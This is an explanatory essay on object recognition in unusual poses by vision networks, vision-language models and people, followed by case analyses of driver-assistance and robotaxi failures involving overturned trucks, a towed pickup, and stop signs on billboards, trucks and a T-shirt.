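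A person who has seen one bus upside down can recognise another, but the network seems not to have learned anything so general. Its training data contained only one upturned object of each class, so it may have relied on shortcuts that would not help with a different bus. Alcorn and colleagues suggest two. All the new pictures had a plain grey background, which was enough to separate them from ordinary photographs, and the network could then tell 30 objects apart by features unrelated to their shape, such as a particular shade of paint.

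The researchers thought that training on many more objects might work, but they couldn't test this because no large public collection of high-quality object models existed. The experiment therefore shows only that training on many poses of one bus is not enough.

Two smaller results support the idea that the training photographs were part of the problem. The group compared some of the bad poses with all of the roughly 1,300 ImageNet photographs in the object's own class and found nothing similar. They also tested balls, which look much the same from every side. Inception-v3 was wrong about three footballs in only 4 or 5 per cent of poses. It misidentified a volleyball and a table-tennis ball nearly half the time, although many of its wrong answers were reasonable, such as "golf ball". The low error rates for footballs might be because ordinary photographs cover most views of a ball, or because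 a football's black and white pattern is easy to recognise.

### Rotation on its own

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of rotation by keeping each object centred at a fixed size and turning it in two-degree steps around one axis at a time. With 17 objects, three axes and three backgrounds, this gave 27,540 images. They chose objects that a standard network recognised more than 90 per cent of the time when upright. They then compared each network's accuracy on poses within 10 degrees of upright with its accuracy on the rest.

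All 38 networks were less accurate on the unusual poses, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 per cent and averaging 29.5 per cent. The most difficult angle was 90 degrees, probably because a vehicle tipped that far often shows the camera only its roof or underside, whereas an upside-down one still shows its side. Even the best network mistook a tank at 90 degrees for a shield and a cannon for a harp, although it recognised a forklift in every orientation.

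That network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had trained on 300 million images. Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs generally did worst, and those trained on a larger version of ImageNet did better. A network apparently also needs varied images and enough parameters to make use of them. One trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures did slightly worse than Noisy Student, whose training had included artificially rotated and slanted copies of its pictures. A much smaller network trained on the same 300 million images as Noisy Student did no better than many networks trained on far fewer.

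Abbas and Deny also help to explain why Alcorn's figure was so low. When they rotated objects around all three axes and also made them smaller, accuracy fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 per cent. For most networks, a simple formula predicted the result:

P(correct when rotated and small) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when small).

A network that recognises an object in 60 per cent of rotations and at 60 per cent of sizes would recognise it in only 36 per cent of the combinations. Alcorn's random poses combined three rotations with changes of position and distance, so even moderate weaknesses could have combined to produce a very low score.

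In the same paper, Abbas and Deny found a much smaller gap using about 10,000 images from Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a set of videos that workers filmed while walking round everyday objects. Accuracy on these images was on average 5.2 per cent lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the CO3D images as on the photographs.

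The two figures differ mainly because the workers didn't turn the objects over. A person who walks round a chair sees its front, sides and back, but the chair stays upright. This is equivalent to turning the chair around a vertical axis, which *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) describes as the most common rotation in everyday observation, because most objects rest on a surface. The computer-drawn set contained the views that the workers never filmed. Its baseline was also stricter, because it compared each object with the same object upright, while the CO3D test compared two sets of photographs that differed in other ways, such as which objects they showed. The 5.2 per cent gap is a fair guide to how these networks handled upright objects seen from different sides, but not to how they would have handled a bus on its side.

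Researchers can also make the gap look larger by searching for the worst views. Wichmann and Geirhos's 2023 review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describes a study that did this. Networks were typically 70 to 80 per cent accurate on standard photographs, but most fell below 20 per cent on views that the researchers had optimised to be difficult. People could easily recognise the published examples. Wichmann and Geirhos concluded that a gap between people and machines remained. But none of these older studies had given people and networks the same rotated images under the same conditions.

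### People and machines on the same images

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2025; first version February 2024) tested people and AI on pictures of 51 kinds of object, such as a canoe and a corkscrew. The pictures were made from computer models and had no backgrounds. The set had 51 upright images and 96 rotated ones, each with a choice of two names, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

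Twenty-four people took the test. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, and a flickering pattern of coloured squares followed immediately to interrupt further visual processing. Each person then saw the same images again with no time limit, and took two seconds on average to answer. Five vision networks and seven vision-language models chose from the same answers.

| Viewer | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
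|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

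With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, but the vision networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the objects were rotated. The networks scored between 91 and 100 per cent on objects within 10 degrees of upright, so the artificial look of the images did not cause the drop.

The selection of images did put the networks at a disadvantage. The researchers had used another network, EfficientNet, to choose the images, and networks tend to make similar mistakes. EfficientNet had got 45 of the 96 rotated images wrong, and its wrong answer was used as the alternative name for each of those. The gap between networks and people was smaller on the rotated images that EfficientNet had got right, where the five networks averaged 80 per cent and people were still almost perfect.

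Gemini 1.5 Flash, which has no body, came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of people with unlimited time. If its score reflects a general ability, a body isn't necessary for recognising objects in strange poses. Ollikka and colleagues list several other possible explanations for the score. Google may have trained Gemini on more images or more rotated objects. The computer models of the objects were available online, so Gemini's training data could have included pictures of them. A vision-language model can also reconsider a picture using the two possible names, as a person can, whereas the vision networks compared their existing scores for the two labels. Google has published too little about Gemini's training for outsiders to choose between these explanations.

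### What the extra time is for

People who saw a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the vision networks. It would be natural to conclude that a quick human glance works like a network, and that people then add something slower. To check this, the researchers asked whether people and networks failed on the same images. They used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

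where c_obs is the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance from their overall scores. Two viewers who are each right 70 per cent of the time will agree on 58 per cent of images by luck (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so only agreement above that level counts.

The networks were significantly more consistent with one another than with people. They labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while people could see from its overall structure that it wasn't one. In that brief glimpse people struggled with a jellyfish that had roughly the shape and colour of a lampshade, but the networks picked up the fine pattern on its body. This fits an earlier experiment, reported by Wichmann and Geirhos, that used pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always said "cat", but networks trained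 on ImageNet followed the texture between 57 and 83 per cent of the time. A network that relies on surface details will do badly when rotation hides those details or makes them look like parts of something else.

The vision networks in the comparison are feed-forward, so they put every image through the same fixed series of steps, whether it is easy or hard to recognise. The brain also has many connections running backwards, from later visual areas to earlier ones. Earlier studies suggest that visual signals travel mainly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds, after which this feedback, known as recurrent processing, begins. The flickering squares would have interrupted it in people who saw the image for 40 milliseconds, but not entirely in those who saw it for 150. Ollikka and colleagues think the feedback may explain the improvement from 69.8 to 88.4 per cent.

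More time could also simply let the brain gather more evidence from a noisy signal. Eye movements and feedback from outside the visual system probably start too late to explain the improvement seen by 150 milliseconds, though they might explain some of the later improvement. The experiment shows that people need longer to recognise rotated objects, but it doesn't show which of these processes takes the extra time.

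An older idea is that people recognise a rotated object by turning it in their heads. In experiments from the early 1970s, people compared two drawings of block figures and decided whether they showed the same shape or mirror images. The further apart the figures' orientations were, the longer people took. Later research found a similar pattern when people named sketches of everyday objects that weren't upright. If mental rotation depends on practice handling objects, the body would have a role in recognition.

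### Tests of newer models

Ollikka's results are for models from 2024, whose makers have since released several newer generations. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The more recent tests use different tasks, so they don't show whether Gemini still leads.

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) comes closest to testing everyday recognition. It measured how well models identified products in flawed photographs. Rotation lowered the odds of a correct answer by 86.8 per cent for GPT, the best model in the test, and by 59.3 per cent for Llama. Because these are reductions in odds, not accuracy, a model that identified 95 per cent of good photographs (odds of 19 to 1) would still identify about 71 per cent after a reduction as large as GPT's. Blur and bad framing reduced both models' performance even more. Identifying a product often depends on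 reading its label, however, so the result may reflect difficulty with rotated text as much as with rotated objects.

Leading models still lagged behind people in recognising shapes in 2025. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the models did much better with shapes of recognisable kinds of object than with abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect with both. The models seem to have relied on familiarity in a way that people did not.

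Tests show that models can recognise things without understanding how they are oriented. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 saw two pictures of an object, the second rotated by 15 degrees, and had to give the direction of the turn. It answered correctly only when the object had turned to the right. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) used pictures whose meaning can change when they are upside down, as a 6 becomes a 9. Many models could read the picture either way up, but when they saw only the original and had to predict the rotated version, their accuracy fell almost to zero. They had probably learned to read both orientations without learning how one turns into the other. A good score for naming rotated objects is therefore not evidence that a model can rotate them mentally.

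Some current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which allows a rough test of whether extra processing helps. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, extra reasoning raised Grok's accuracy from 64.3 to 100 per cent, but Claude's rose only from zero to 35.1 per cent and Gemini's from zero to 6.8. GPT scored above 96 per cent with or without it. Claude read a chart of downward symbols perfectly without extra reasoning, so its failure depended on the direction of the symbols. Extra reasoning can help a model that already has the relevant information about the picture, but it doesn't reliably make up for missing information. Written reasoning is very different from feedback between visual areas in a brain, so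 these results don't directly test Ollikka's explanation.

### Handling objects and seeing more of them

A body could help with recognition in two ways. A child who turns over a toy bus sees its underside, which is an unusual view. The child also feels which way their hands turned the toy, so they know how that view came about. More varied images could provide the unusual views, but they wouldn't include the movement that produced them.

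The network studies mostly concern the views from which objects are seen. Larger and more varied collections of photographs narrowed the gap substantially, which counts against the prediction that pictures can't help. But none of the studies gave a network experience handling objects, so they can't show whether that experience would have helped it learn faster or make fewer odd mistakes.

Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, studied the role of action in people's mental rotation. Fifteen participants, after four others were excluded, compared block figures in virtual reality. In one condition they could only look at the figures, while in the other they could turn one of them with a thumbstick, although it disappeared as it turned. They took about as long in both conditions and were slightly more accurate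 when they could turn the figure. They made only about one turn per trial, and usually stopped once the figures were within 45 degrees of each other.

Being able to act at that moment therefore made little difference. But every participant had already spent a lifetime handling objects, so the experiment can't show whether they needed that experience to learn the skill.

Khazoum and colleagues also built a network that performs the task and reproduces much of how people behave on it. Its first part learned from 50,000 pairs of pictures showing the same figure in two poses. During training, the network rotated its internal representation of one picture to match the pose of the other, then had to reproduce that other picture. The training used the rotation between the two views, which is the kind of information a child gets from turning a toy. The network learned a form of mental rotation this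 way, which suggests that knowing how one view leads to another is useful and that a program can supply that knowledge without a body. The network worked only with block figures, so the result may not extend to school buses.

A body can also give an AI the wrong experience. A robotaxi passes upright trucks from many directions but never turns one over, so its cameras gather roughly the views that the CO3D workers filmed. Its makers may have to provide views of overturned or towed trucks, from simulation or rare recordings, before it meets one on the road. The car may not need to identify the truck to avoid a collision, since lidar can detect a solid object without classifying it. But as Alcorn and colleagues point out, the car still has to estimate some of the object's properties to respond well.

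People see objects in more positions when they handle them, so the existing data can't separate the effect of handling from the effect of seeing more positions. An experiment could separate them by having one group turn unfamiliar objects by hand while another group watched recordings of exactly the same views. If the first group then recognised the objects better in new poses, they would have learned something from handling them that they could not have learned from the views alone. Researchers could run the same test on two networks by giving both the same pictures, but giving only one network data on how the object had turned between pictures.

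## Two collisions with trucks in unusual positions

The pose studies tested networks on pictures of single objects, where mistakes had no consequences. On 1 June 2020, a Tesla in Taiwan drove into a truck that was lying on its side. On 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. These crashes resemble the failures in the pose studies less than they seem to, because nobody has established why the Tesla failed to stop, and Waymo's cars wrongly predicted where the pickup would go.

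### A truck across a motorway in Taiwan

According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), the delivery truck overturned at 6:35 a.m., after its driver swerved to avoid a car he had been following too closely. The Drive's *Autopilot Blamed for Tesla's Crash Into Overturned Truck* (2020) reported that the truck blocked the two left-most lanes, with its roof facing oncoming traffic. A warning sign stood 100 metres behind it, and most vehicles slowed and changed lanes.

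Nine minutes later, a white Tesla Model 3 approached in the inside lane. Traffic cameras recorded the crash, and Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes another vehicle slowing and driving round the truck as the Tesla came closer. The truck driver was standing 25 to 30 metres behind the wreck to warn people, according to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*. The Tesla headed straight for him at full speed, and he had to get out of its way. White smoke came off its tyres as it reached where he had been standing, and it then crashed through the truck's roof. Neither driver was seriously hurt.

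The Tesla's driver told police that he had set Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and controls speed, to 110 kilometres per hour. Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive and be ready to take over, but he had expected the car to detect any obstacle and slow down. He braked when he realised that it wouldn't slow down.

By then he had no chance of stopping. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 31 metres every second. If it brakes hard, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

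v² / 2a = 30.6² / (2 × 8) ≈ 58 metres.

A car that starts braking 25 to 30 metres from a truck will hit it at about 80 kilometres per hour. If the driver had responded within a second of passing the warning sign, he could have stopped about 10 metres before the truck.

The video doesn't show whether Autopilot was on, or whether the driver or the car applied the brakes. CleanTechnica's *The Latest "My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck"* pointed out soon afterwards that nobody had analysed the car's data recorder. Police were still investigating when the news reports appeared, and neither they nor Tesla seems to have published a cause since.

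### Three guesses about the cause

Taiwan News collected several conjectures about the cause. One Tesla owner who had seen the footage suggested that the car's sensors could not detect the odd shape of an overturned truck. This is the explanation that fits the pose studies. A camera behind an upright truck records doors, lights and wheels, but this truck appeared as a large, plain rectangle.

Other owners blamed the truck's white paint or the reflection of the sun. Autoblog's *Watch a Model 3 drive straight into a flipped semi* (2020) described the day as clear and sunny. Tesla had given a similar explanation for a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, saying that Autopilot had failed to perceive a white trailer against a "brightly lit sky", according to Cars.com's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released*. That trailer was upright, so its position can't have been the problem.

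A car expert quoted in the China Times said that Tesla's automatic braking worked only for moving vehicles, and that the car would warn of a stationary object but not brake for it. One possible reason is that designers often filter out radar echoes from stationary objects unless a camera confirms that something is in the way. To the radar of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a stopped truck gets closer at 30 metres per second, but so do road signs, bridges and crash barriers, and a car that braked for all of them would brake constantly. Nobody has shown that this filtering happened in the Taiwan collision.

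These explanations imply different things about what the same car would have done in other situations.

| If the cause was | White truck parked upright in sunlight | Dark truck on its side |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar view of a truck | The car stops | The car crashes |
| A pale surface in bright light | The car crashes | The car stops |
| No braking for stationary objects | The car crashes | The car crashes |

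The causes could also have combined. If the software ignored the radar echo, the car would have depended on its cameras, which could have missed the truck because of its position or its colour. We can't tell from a single crash which of these happened. Only a failure caused by the truck's position would make the Taiwan crash an example of the problem that the pose studies measured.

### Later crashes into overturned trucks

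Teslas have hit other overturned trucks since then. On 5 May 2021, a driver died near Fontana, California, when his Model 3 struck one at about 2:40 a.m. KABC's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021) reported that the truck had overturned five minutes earlier. The Wall Street Journal obtained video and partial data from the car and showed them to experts for a 2024 documentary, which VoiceTube has transcribed. One expert thought Tesla had not trained the system on pictures of an overturned double trailer, so "it just didn't know what it was". The truck had some lights on, but they were in unusual positions. The expert said a person would have seen that something big was in the middle of the road.

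This is the clearest statement of the unfamiliar-view explanation, and sunlight can't have played a part at that hour. But it is an expert's opinion based on partial data. Tesla replied that the car had warned the driver 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun braking before the impact. If the car did brake, its software had detected some obstacle, though too late, whether or not it could identify the truck.

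The documentary also describes a 2021 crash near Los Angeles in which a Tesla hit a crashed pickup at full speed. An anonymous hacker had given the newspaper raw data from this car. One camera had detected the truck and another had not. A former Tesla employee who used to label training images said he had often seen a car's cameras place the same object in different positions, which he blamed on poor calibration. A car with this fault could miss an obstacle even if its software had been trained on thousands of images of overturned trucks.

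A third crash into an overturned truck happened near Naples, Florida, on 31 May 2026. WGCU's *Three Naples men dead after car hits overturned truck on I-75* (2026) reported that shortly before 4 a.m., a Tesla hit the underside of a box truck and a driver who had stopped to help. That driver and two of the Tesla's passengers died. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* (2026) reported that Tesla later told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that a driver-assistance system had been in use. Tesla withheld the software version and its description of the crash as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which system it was or what the car detected.

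No official finding on the cause of any of these crashes appears to be public, although NHTSA opened an investigation into the Fontana crash. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers Autopilot crashes in general. Investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes and identified 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. They could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211. In 59 of those 109, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. At the Taiwan driver's speed, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds.

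NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. It didn't single out overturned trucks or explain why the software had failed to respond. The investigation began with crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working, and emergency vehicles are normally upright. Since Teslas on Autopilot also hit vehicles in ordinary positions, a crash into an overturned truck doesn't by itself show that the truck's position was the cause.

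NHTSA is still investigating whether Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, detects when glare or dust has reduced what its cameras can see. It began a closer analysis in March 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

### What an attentive driver would have known in Taiwan

A driver watching the road in Taiwan would not have needed to recognise the white rectangle as the roof of a truck, because anything that size in a lane is a reason to brake. The driver could also have seen that the cars ahead were changing lanes and that a man was standing on the motorway, where people don't stand without a reason. Understanding why he was there takes both social and physical knowledge. The drivers who went round the truck may have used any of these clues.

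People also hit overturned trucks. In February 2022, on another motorway in the same county, a lorry driver with no reported driver assistance struck the underside of a small truck lying on its side, killing the small truck's driver. It was raining and still dark, and the truck had no lights on and no warning sign behind it. The Chiayi District Court nevertheless found in *臺灣嘉義地方法院刑事簡易判決* (2024) that the road was lit and visibility was good, and it convicted the lorry driver of causing death by negligence. He presumably knew what to do about a truck in the road, but common sense helps drivers only once they have noticed that something is wrong. The man in the Tesla also had a lifetime of experience with solid objects, but he noticed too late.

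### A pickup towed backwards in Phoenix

The cause of the Phoenix collisions is better known because Waymo investigated them and filed a recall with NHTSA. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company describes a tow truck driving straight ahead in a center turn lane. It was pulling a pickup backwards, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane on the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup, which was still in the same position. Neither car had passengers, both were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt.

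The pickup stayed at an angle because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned. Since it was travelling backwards, these would have been its front wheels, which steer. An ordinary trailer's wheels don't steer, so it settles into line behind the vehicle pulling it. But if a towed vehicle's trailing wheels are stuck at 20 degrees to its body, they roll freely along a straight road only when they point down the road, so the vehicle travels straight ahead with its body at about 20 degrees to the road.

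In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributed the collisions to this "persistent orientation mismatch", which led its software to predict the pickup's future motion incorrectly. The company didn't report any failure to detect or recognise the pickup. Of the three jobs of driving software, Waymo located the fault in prediction, whereas the pose studies tested perception, so a perfect score on Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects would not have prevented the fault.

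Waymo hasn't explained how its software made the prediction. The following example is only an illustration of how a vehicle's angle can produce a large error, and is not Waymo's method. Suppose a vehicle is moving straight down the road at 10 metres per second, but its body points 30 degrees to one side. Software that assumes vehicles travel in the direction they point will expect it to drift sideways. After time t, the sideways error is

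v × t × sin θ.

After 2 seconds the vehicle has travelled 20 metres, and the forecast is 20 × sin 30° = 10 metres too far to the side. US traffic lanes are usually about 3.7 metres wide, so the error is nearly three lanes. The car may plan a path through space the vehicle still occupies if the vehicle's body points away from the car's lane, or brake for no reason if it points towards it.

The assumption behind this mistake is usually right. A car that is starting to change lanes turns slightly before it has moved far to the side, so its angle is an early sign of the lane change. A pickup towed at an angle shows the same sign for minutes without changing lanes. A person would soon see that the pickup wasn't drifting and stop expecting it to. A program that makes a new forecast from the angle several times a second will repeat the error each time, unless it also checks its earlier forecasts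 against what happened.

A human driver would also have known that nobody was steering the pickup and that, although it was angled and facing backwards, it would go wherever the tow truck pulled it. A cautious driver would have stayed well back in case it swung out further. Unlike much of the know-how that Dreyfus had in mind, this knowledge is easy to put into words. The robotaxis lacked it or failed to use it, even though they had bodies and plenty of practice. By the time of the recall, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver.

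### The software fix

Waymo began sending out corrected software on 20 December 2023, nine days after the collisions, and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It filed the recall in February, after finishing the updates, so the recall mainly put the problem on record.

Waymo says it tested the fix thoroughly, and the quick response shows that its engineers could trace a failure to a particular part of the software and change it. But the recall report describes the remedy only as "a new software release". Waymo might have added a special rule for towed vehicles, trained the prediction software on more examples of them, or made the software rely more on how a vehicle has been moving and less on which way it is facing.

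Some of these changes would help in new situations more than others. A rule about tow trucks would not help with a car sliding sideways on ice, but a forecast based on observed motion might. Extra training examples might or might not help, and they carried over poorly in Alcorn and colleagues' retraining experiment. Even the most general of these changes would not amount to understanding towing. A person who understands towing also knows that the pickup will stop when the tow truck stops, and may come loose if a chain breaks. Waymo later had to recall its software over other unusual scenes, so whatever it changed in Phoenix did not prepare the cars for surprises in general.

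The update reached every car in the fleet, including those that had never been near a tow truck, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn from their own mistakes. But learning this way took days, so the second robotaxi was still running the same software when it came up behind the pickup a few minutes after the first had hit it.

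## Pictures of stop signs and traffic lights carried on trucks

In Phoenix, Waymo's software detected the towed pickup but misjudged where it would go. Other cars have correctly detected a stop sign or traffic light but wrongly treated it as applying to their road. The best-known examples are a billboard and a truckload of traffic lights, both in 2021, and a man in a T-shirt in 2024. Nobody reported a crash in any of them. The evidence for these cases comes from videos the public posted online, so it is weaker than Waymo's own account of Phoenix.

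### The school-bus billboard

On 14 April 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman posted that his Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard there. The billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed a stop sign beside an enormous police officer, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes a second video, in which the car, with Autopilot on, slows from 35 miles per hour to a full stop in the middle of the road.

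This is fairly good evidence. Tesla released no data, but the car braked repeatedly in one place, and it would be quite a coincidence if something else made it stop next to a giant picture of a stop sign.

Other mistakes looked similar but happened because the software detected something that wasn't there. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) reported that Teslas had mistaken a low, yellow moon for a traffic light and a Burger King sign for a stop sign. Tesla fixed the Burger King error with an update. A better detector can learn to tell a restaurant sign from a stop sign, but it would, if anything, detect the stop sign pictured on Weedman's billboard more reliably.

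### The truck full of traffic lights

About seven weeks later, another Tesla driver posted a video of a Model 3's dashboard display to Reddit. AI Incident Database's *Incident 533* dates the case to 2 June 2021, based on a tweet and one article. The car was travelling at about 80 miles per hour behind a truck, and the display showed traffic lights streaming out of the back of the truck and over the car. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch* recounts that the driver then posted a clip of the truck, which was carrying three traffic lights that were switched off.

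Tesla hasn't explained the stream, but it would make sense if the software treated traffic lights as fixed to the ground. A car doing 80 miles per hour approaches a real traffic light at about 36 metres per second, but the lights on the truck stayed roughly the same distance ahead. If the software placed each detected light at a fixed spot on the road, the display would show the car passing it a moment later, with another light already placed further on. That is nearly always correct for traffic lights, as is treating a vehicle as travelling in the direction it points.

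The car doesn't seem to have done anything dangerous. According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, it never appeared to brake for the lights. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) says the lights caused Autopilot to disengage, but the Futurism article it cites doesn't mention that.

It isn't clear why the car kept going. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of its owner's manual, says that this feature slows the car for every traffic light it detects, even one that is off. But the feature was optional, so the driver may not have switched it on. It also ignores lights that the display shows as faded.

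### The man in the T-shirt

Jason Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, tested Waymo's robotaxis using a T-shirt with a stop sign on the front. In his first video, he came out from behind parked cars and showed the shirt, and the robotaxi stopped.

Viewers objected that the car might have stopped because Carr looked as if he was about to walk into the road. He tried again from the pavement, and CarExpert reported that robotaxis stopped in three of four further tests and moved off when he walked away or hid the shirt. Carscoops reported mixed results at night, perhaps because a T-shirt reflects less light than a real sign.

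Moving to the pavement made the objection weaker, but a cautious car might still stop for a man who stands at the kerb and faces traffic. Carr could have checked this by standing in the same place in a plain shirt, and neither report mentions that he did. He also needed more cars. Suppose that four more had passed him in a plain shirt and none had stopped. There would then have been three stops in eight tests. If the shirt made no difference, the chance that all three would fall among the four stop-sign tests is

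4 / 56 ≈ 7 per cent,

because there are 56 ways to choose three tests out of eight, and 4 of them use only stop-sign tests. Even that result would have been suggestive rather than conclusive.

The best evidence that the shirt stopped the cars is that they drove off when Carr hid it, even though he was still standing there. Carr thought they had mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. That would fit their waiting, since a car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round, as in Koopman's example. Waymo did not immediately reply to Carscoops, so his explanation remains a guess. But OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, a database entry with an AI-generated summary, states as fact that the software took the shirt for a real signal.

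Stopping may also have been a reasonable gamble. Let p be the probability that a sign is a real instruction, M the cost of ignoring a real one, and S the cost of stopping for no reason. Stopping is the better choice when

p > S / (M + S).

If ignoring a real sign is 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever p is above about 2 per cent. On a quiet street, it could make sense to stop for a stop sign on a shirt, even when it is almost certainly just a picture. On a motorway, where a sudden stop can cause a pile-up, S is much larger and the car should need much better evidence before stopping. Waymo hasn't said whether its software weighs the two errors in this way.

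### Reports from 2025 and 2026

More recent examples are harder to verify. Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc*, a Romanian news report from February 2026, repeats a British newspaper's story that a driverless car in London braked for actors pictured on the side of a bus. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the story to John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York, who said the advert was life-size and the car made an emergency stop. Guessing Headlights blames Waymo in its headline, but Antena 3 doesn't name the company. The advert was for a 2015 film, so the incident may be much older than the reports.

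If the story is true, the car made a simpler mistake than Weedman's Tesla did, because there were no pedestrians where it detected them. People make this mistake too. Jalopnik's *Drivers Call Cops After Being Fooled By A Sticker* reported in 2026 that several people in Missouri had called the police after mistaking a man pictured on a truck trailer's doors for a real man standing in the back. It also mentioned a 2025 test in which Tesla's driver-assistance software drove into a wall with a road painted on it.

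Researchers have also shown that people can use printed signs to mislead some experimental driving models that read text, although Ismail (2026) notes in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that existing vehicles aren't necessarily at risk.

### A correct detection and a wrong instruction

Elhafsi and colleagues argue that the software detected the objects correctly, because the billboard did have a picture of a stop sign on it and the truck was carrying traffic lights. Developers train detectors on large collections of labelled images. Common collections such as BDD100K don't separate working traffic lights from those that drivers should disregard, so training on them rewards a detector for finding lights like the ones on the truck.

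The mistake comes in the next step, planning. A simple planner might have a rule to stop at the point on its route nearest to any stop sign the detector finds. Elhafsi's group programmed a simulated car this way to recreate these scenes. The detector's output shows that a stop sign is visible, but the planner's decision should depend on whether the sign applies to this car. The rule works at ordinary junctions, where a visible stop sign nearly always applies, and fails when the car reaches a billboard with a picture of one.

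Elhafsi and colleagues say that no single component is to blame for such failures. Whether that is true depends partly on how engineers define the detector's job. If they trained it to find only the signs that apply to the car, braking for the billboard would count as a detection error. But they would need many labelled examples of signs that don't apply.

An end-to-end network has a similar problem. It could learn to ignore billboards by copying people who drive past them, without anyone writing a rule. But to learn that an octagon alone isn't a reason to stop, it needs enough recordings of people seeing one and driving on, and these are rare. Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end design, so the 2021 videos are poor evidence of how its current cars would behave.

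### Why familiar parts hide an unfamiliar scene

These scenes are semantic anomalies, which Elhafsi and colleagues define as "tricky" combinations of observations that are individually in-distribution but together out-of-distribution for the whole system. The software's training data includes many stop signs and many billboards, but few or no billboards with a stop sign on them.

Engineers already have programs that warn when an input is unlike the training data. One common method turns each camera image into a list of numbers, x, and measures how far it lies from the lists for ordinary driving images:

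D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the average of the ordinary lists, and Σ is a measure of how much their numbers vary and how they vary together. If D, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is above a set limit, the program raises a warning. This can work well for an elephant in the road. But a street with a billboard looks much like any other street, and changing the billboard's picture from a hamburger to a stop sign may hardly change D.

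Another method estimates how uncertain the object detector is. This helps when the detector's output is a guess, but a large, clear picture of a stop sign should produce little uncertainty. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that even a detector that measured its uncertainty perfectly could report the sign on the billboard without a warning. These methods can still catch a semantic anomaly if one of its parts also looks odd.

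### Half a million pairs

Engineers could instead list the combinations that change what a sign means. Suppose that a road scene can contain 1,000 kinds of thing, such as stop signs, billboards, trucks and T-shirts. The number of different pairs is

(1,000 × 999) / 2 = 499,500.

Most pairs don't matter, since a stop sign near a tree is still a stop sign, but somebody would have to check them to find the ones that do. At one minute per pair, this would take one person about four years of full-time work. Checking the 166,167,000 sets of three at the same rate would take nearly 1,400 years.

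The relation between two objects matters as well as which objects appear together. Drivers must obey a stop sign standing in front of a billboard but not one printed on it. In 2021, Jalopnik warned that a Tesla trained to ignore signs on billboards might miss a real one that lined up with a billboard behind it. It also expected a special fix for the traffic-light truck to work only until a truck of a different design came along.

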